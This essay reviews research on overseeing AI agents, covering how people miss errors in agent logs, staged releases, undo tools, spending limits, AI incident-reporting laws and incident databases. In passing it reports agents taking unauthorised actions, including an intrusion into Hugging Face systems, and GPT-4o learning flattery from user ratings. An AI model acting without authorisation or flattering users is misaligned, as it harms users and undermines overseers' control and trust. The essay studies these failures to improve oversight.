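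Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper cites stronger evidence for some parts of the argument than for others. The claim that people often check AI badly is well supported. In one cited study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In others, users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

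These studies don't show that the people in them were once better at checking. The paper also cites initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. Its accounts from programmers who find supervising agents stultifying are more relevant, though these programmers chose to write about it. A direct test would measure how well people find faults before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with people who had done other work. The closest evidence comes from the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, which suggest different conclusions.

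Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that users check even less carefully. Something similar happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, though that episode didn't involve tired overseers.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. Adapting may be harder for these reasons, but people could still manage it.

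### Finding errors in an agent's record

Agents usually leave a record of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can use such a record to find mistakes. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's record lists each action with an explanation and screenshots.

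In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

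The second study tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, but took longer. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so the rates aren't a fair comparison. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

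For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the matching steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
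| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the published averages.)

The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more often. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting right answers they might otherwise have rejected. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. Part of the reason may be that the researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement got a green tick. AI checkers that rely on a record written by the agent have the same weakness.

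With 12 participants, any of these differences could be partly due to chance. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so real users may catch fewer errors. Participants found the list of assumptions useful because it included choices they might not have thought to question, such as whether the family lived in the state and qualified for a discount.

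### What experienced users do

Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

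If so, experienced users resemble the reviewer who reads the riskier half. But *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Fatigue could also explain why people stop asking the agent to wait for permission, but it doesn't easily explain why they interrupt more. Harder tasks might explain both changes, and users who had bad experiences may have given up long before their 750th session. The data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or what they failed to notice. And someone watching the agent can't stop an action that takes only seconds, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

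Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent probably needed less correction, though staff may also have checked its work less closely. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that people who knew more about the subject had more successful sessions, although experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. This fits the argument that overseers need to understand the work, but suggests that they may not all need to be experts.

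Even experts can be slow to detect unauthorised actions by AI agents. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its agents took unauthorised actions on 11–13 July that were not discovered until 20 July. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions dating back to April.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can keep up with agents, which is why the company in He's study relied on them heavily. It is less clear whether they find the same faults as people. The best comparisons come from reviews of scientific papers, not code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so an AI reviewer can add something useful to a human panel.

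Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more human ones. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers covered only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that human reviewers made. AI reviewers that make the same criticisms may also miss the same problems, as models with correlated errors do, but the overlap doesn't prove this.

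The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones. In their survey, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Human reviewers at the conference could still catch those points, but at the software company, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026.

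## What shortens the delay, and what does each measure miss?

If a company leaves a third of the changes to a program unread, some faulty ones will reach users, and the company has to limit the harm they do. It can release a new version to a few people first, make an agent's actions reversible, and cap how much the agent may do in a day. Incident reports and records help mainly after somebody has recognised the harm.

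### Releasing to a few people first

By the earlier formula, a faulty update causes d(n + VF) excess harms, where n is the number of decisions needed as evidence and VF is the number made during all the other delays. A staged release at first applies the update to only a share s of decisions, which reduces the total to d(n + sVF). The company still needs n decisions as evidence, but fewer people are exposed to the update during the other delays.

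In the system that makes 10 million decisions a day, an update raises harmful outcomes from 10 to 11 in 1,000. If the company first applies the update to 1% of decisions, it affects 100,000 a day, and gathering evidence from 85,000 takes about 20 hours instead of 12 minutes at full release. If the company needs three more days to act, the update causes about 385 excess harms (85 + 300) instead of about 30,000. The other 99% of decisions provide a comparison over the same hours, and that group is so large that chance variation in it raises the number of decisions needed by only 1%.

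A smaller stage isn't always better. If the update would lower harmful outcomes by 0.1 points, everyone outside the stage goes without that benefit while the company gathers evidence.

| Share of decisions using the update | Time to gather evidence | Excess harms if the update is bad | Harms not prevented meanwhile if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 minutes | 30,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 hours | 3,100 | 770 |
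| 1% | 20 hours | 385 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 8.5 days | 115 | 85,000 |

Most updates make a product cheaper or more pleasant to use rather than safer, so the last column is usually close to zero and a 1% stage is a sensible choice. But if the update restores a missing dose limit, a long stage would probably hurt more people than it protected.

A stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. In the dosing case, the first child reached hospital on day 9, so a company that watched for 20 hours would have found nothing and released the update to everyone. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, a 1% stage has to run for at least that long, causing about 3,000 excess harms, compared with 300,000 under a full release. The stage is still worthwhile, but a company that releases a new version every week would have four newer ones by then. Detecting slow harms therefore requires a long-term holdout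 group. Rare harms also take longer to detect in a small stage. By the rule of three, reaching a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm takes about seven hours at full release and 30 days at 1%.

Lengthening a stage doesn't help if nobody measures the outcome. Trials with small groups missed both GPT-4o's flattery and the three faults in Claude. Some harms occur only at large scale. If the dosing assistant told every worried parent to ring the same poison centre, the centre could probably handle calls from 1% of them, but not from all of them.

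### Undoing what an agent did

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for reversible agents. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the command beforehand, so an agent could act first as long as its user could undo the action. The software can save a copy of an email before deleting it, or pair a command that posts a message with one that removes it. If it has no reverse command, it prompts the language model to write one and records whether that worked. For actions that can't be undone, the fallback is "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read email but not send it.

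The simplest undo is a snapshot, a copy of how things were before the agent acted. It works well if nobody has changed anything since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when an agent edits a file and somebody else edits it afterward. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved both the correction and the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the software left the decision to a person. A snapshot therefore becomes less useful the longer an error goes undetected, because restoring it would erase more of the work people have done since.

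A holding period delays when an action becomes final. Railway, for example, now allows 48 hours to reverse a deletion. That would have been enough for PocketOS, whose founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, but not in the dosing case, where detection took 58 days. A holding period also delays every legitimate action. Few people would mind deleted files lingering for two days, but many would object if their rent took two days longer to arrive.

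A compensating action makes up for an action that nobody can strictly reverse. If an agent books the wrong hotel, it can cancel the room and pay the fee. The traveller is then roughly where she started, except that she has lost the fee and someone else may have taken the room she wanted.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods. When an agent arranges a trip, the software lets it reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel those, but holds back the confirmation email until every step has succeeded. If the flight fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test on 30 online-shop tasks, the researchers gave every call to an outside tool a 30% chance of going wrong. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. With most alternatives, the rate was 0–7%, but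 restoring a saved state and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails it should have stopped and released all 500 valid ones.

This is good evidence about recovery from technical failures, though with 30 tasks the true rate could be from about 37% to 75%. It is much weaker evidence about well-meant errors. Atomix by itself doesn't check whether an action makes sense, so if the agent books the wrong city and every step succeeds, the booking becomes final and the email goes out.

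Repairs can also add new errors. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a common fault in which an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent that has charged a customer $1,200 sees only an error message and may charge her again. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials.

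One remedy is to give each payment a unique label so that the bank's computer can detect and ignore repeats. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But only three of the 12 tasks in the test involved a service that checked such labels, and the average gain across all 12 could have been due to chance. The main study used small models, although Sah and colleagues found that commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

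To see how often an undo is possible, Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, into five classes.

| What the tool does to the world | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 333 | Act freely |
| Makes a change it can restore exactly | 31 | Act, then tell the user |
| Makes a change it can offset at a known cost | 18 | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
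| Makes a change that is hard to reverse | 39 | Ask every time |
| Makes an irreversible change | 115 | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% fall into the irreversible class. These labels are a first draft, made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 were in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

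The rules would also interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that they would have triggered 1,904 requests for approval. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Users who already approve nearly every request may not read these any more carefully.

Undoing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. An agent can delete a message it sent, but the recipient may already have read it, forwarded it or acted on it. A lost place on a waiting list can be just as hard to restore. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of physical harm done by a robot, for which someone can at best pay compensation.

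The same paper notes that banks already void fraudulent payments and that US law lets people dispute credit card charges. Extending this to agents' mistakes would protect users, but somebody has to bear the cost. A shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Developers and users might also supervise agents less carefully if they knew others would pay for the mistakes. The paper suggests insurance as a remedy, with users paying a premium and part of each loss.

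### Spending and rate limits

A limit on how many actions an agent can take reduces the harm from a fault even if nobody is watching. Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, which average 40 a day at $25 each. On Friday at 6 pm a fault makes it issue 20 refunds a minute, and nobody looks until 9 am on Monday. Without a limit, the agent could issue 75,600 refunds, worth $1.89 million. With a limit of 60 a day, it could issue at most 240 over the four calendar days, worth $6,000. If reaching the limit also sends a message to the owner's phone, she may learn about the fault within minutes.

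The limit sometimes blocks honest refunds. If requests arrive at random, they exceed the limit of 60 on about one day in 800. Lowering the limit to 50 would save at most another $1,000 over the weekend, but it would turn away honest customers on about one day in 19. Real requests also come in bursts, for instance after Christmas, so the limit would tend to block refunds when the shop was busiest.

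A slow error can stay under the limit indefinitely. If the agent wrongly grants five extra refunds a day, it will seldom reach the limit of 60, but the error will cost the shop about $45,600 over a year, more than seven times the worst loss from the weekend with a limit in place.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment with both kinds of loss. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office, and Claude lost money by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to staff who asked. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A $100 limit on any single gift would have prevented the PlayStation giveaway but not the discounts.

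A limit on each copy of an agent doesn't limit the total across all copies. If 1,000 shops use the same faulty agent, each with a limit of 60 refunds, together they could lose $1.5 million a day. The company that supplies the agent would need its own alarm on total refunds.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) attributes 27 of the 199 incidents in its catalogue to "unchecked authority". In these incidents, an agent took a serious step without the confirmation, limit or narrower powers that an organisation would impose on a person. The catalogue contains 77 incidents without an attacker from the first ten months of 2026, compared with 13 from all of 2025, but much of that rise may reflect wider use of agents and more interest from journalists.

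### Would a slow, well-meant harm trigger a reporting law?

Several laws now set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents.

| Rule | In force | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
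| EU Code of Practice | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that signed it and make the most powerful general-purpose models | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control or tampering with a model that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
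| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Close to California's, after amendments | 72 hours |

Two of these dates changed recently. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 applies only to these systems, so in practice it is delayed too. New York settled its start date in 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

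The dosing case would probably not trigger either American law. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also limits the term to certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by the model, or a model that evades control. An answer about painkillers that left out a line would therefore probably not count, even if it injured a thousand children.

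European rules fit this case better, because liver failure is serious harm to health whatever the cause. But Article 73 would apply only if the assistant counted as high-risk, and an assistant for general questions may not. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly point out that most agents fall under the Act without necessarily being high-risk. The Code of Practice would cover the case if the company had signed it and built a sufficiently powerful model itself.

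Even then, the deadline would do little to shorten the delay, because a company can report only what it knows. In the dosing case, the company accepted on day 58 that its update was the cause, so a 15-day deadline would fall on day 73, a week after the last faulty copy stopped running. A report could still help other companies whose assistants leave out the same limit. If regulators also received reports from hospitals, they might connect the cases before the company did.

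Flattery and loneliness would almost certainly trigger none of these laws. The Code of Practice does include serious harm to mental health, but someone would have to link a particular person's illness to the model. An average rise in loneliness across millions of people has no specific date and no identifiable victim. To catch it, a law would have to require regular measurements, such as results from a holdout group, as well as reports of single events.

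Disclosure to investors has the same gap. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that matter financially. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Their filings didn't mention even the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures and 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This is probably because such harms seldom give any one person grounds to sue, so they cost the company little. Between 2016–19 and 2024–26, the share missed fell from 61% to 19% for system failures, but hardly fell for harms to society.

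### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need to find out what caused a reported incident. The first is a log of everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its written reasoning, though that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The second is the exact version of the system, a record of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the system so that they can rerun the incident. The third is which tools the agent had, what permissions it had to use them, and what state they were in before and after the incident.

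At PocketOS, for example, investigators would need the log to see where the agent found the key and the hosting company's records to see what the key allowed, but no single company had both.

Sometimes investigators don't know which company to ask. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified the company behind it. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests, and the origin became clear only when the two investigations connected.

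Logs also have to be kept for longer than it takes to detect the error. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If the company in the dosing case deleted conversations after 30 days, then by day 58 it would have lost those from the first four weeks. It could no longer trace the parents who got the faulty answer earliest, whose children had had the most time to fall ill. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for longer once an incident needs investigating, and wherever serious incidents are likely. But an extension that starts with an investigation can't recover logs deleted before anyone noticed the harm. Longer storage for risky subjects would help in the dosing case only if the company had thought of medicine as one, and it would also mean holding sensitive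 questions about children's health for longer.

Public databases contain little of this information because they rely mostly on news reports. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same model of self-driving car. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database might record both as collisions with similar injuries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four established collections and finds that none requires an explicit record of how an agent failed. Only the AI Incident Database has optional fields for an AI system's autonomy and the causes of a failure.

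The collections also differ greatly in size. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 and another 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to an incident. Their definitions differ slightly, and the OECD groups news articles into incidents, whereas the AI Incident Database links public reports to individual records.

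Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two of the collections. The AIAAIC repository had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two collections were compiled independently, the AI Incident Database contains six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%, so its 16 incidents would be about 30% of a total of about 53. Together the two collections list 30 incidents, so they would be missing more than 40% of the total.

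This is a rough estimate from small numbers, and the two collections may give the same incident different titles. The true total is more likely to be above the estimate than below it, because both collections depend on the press and so tend to find the same famous cases. The overlap also can't be used to estimate harms that no one has connected to an AI system.
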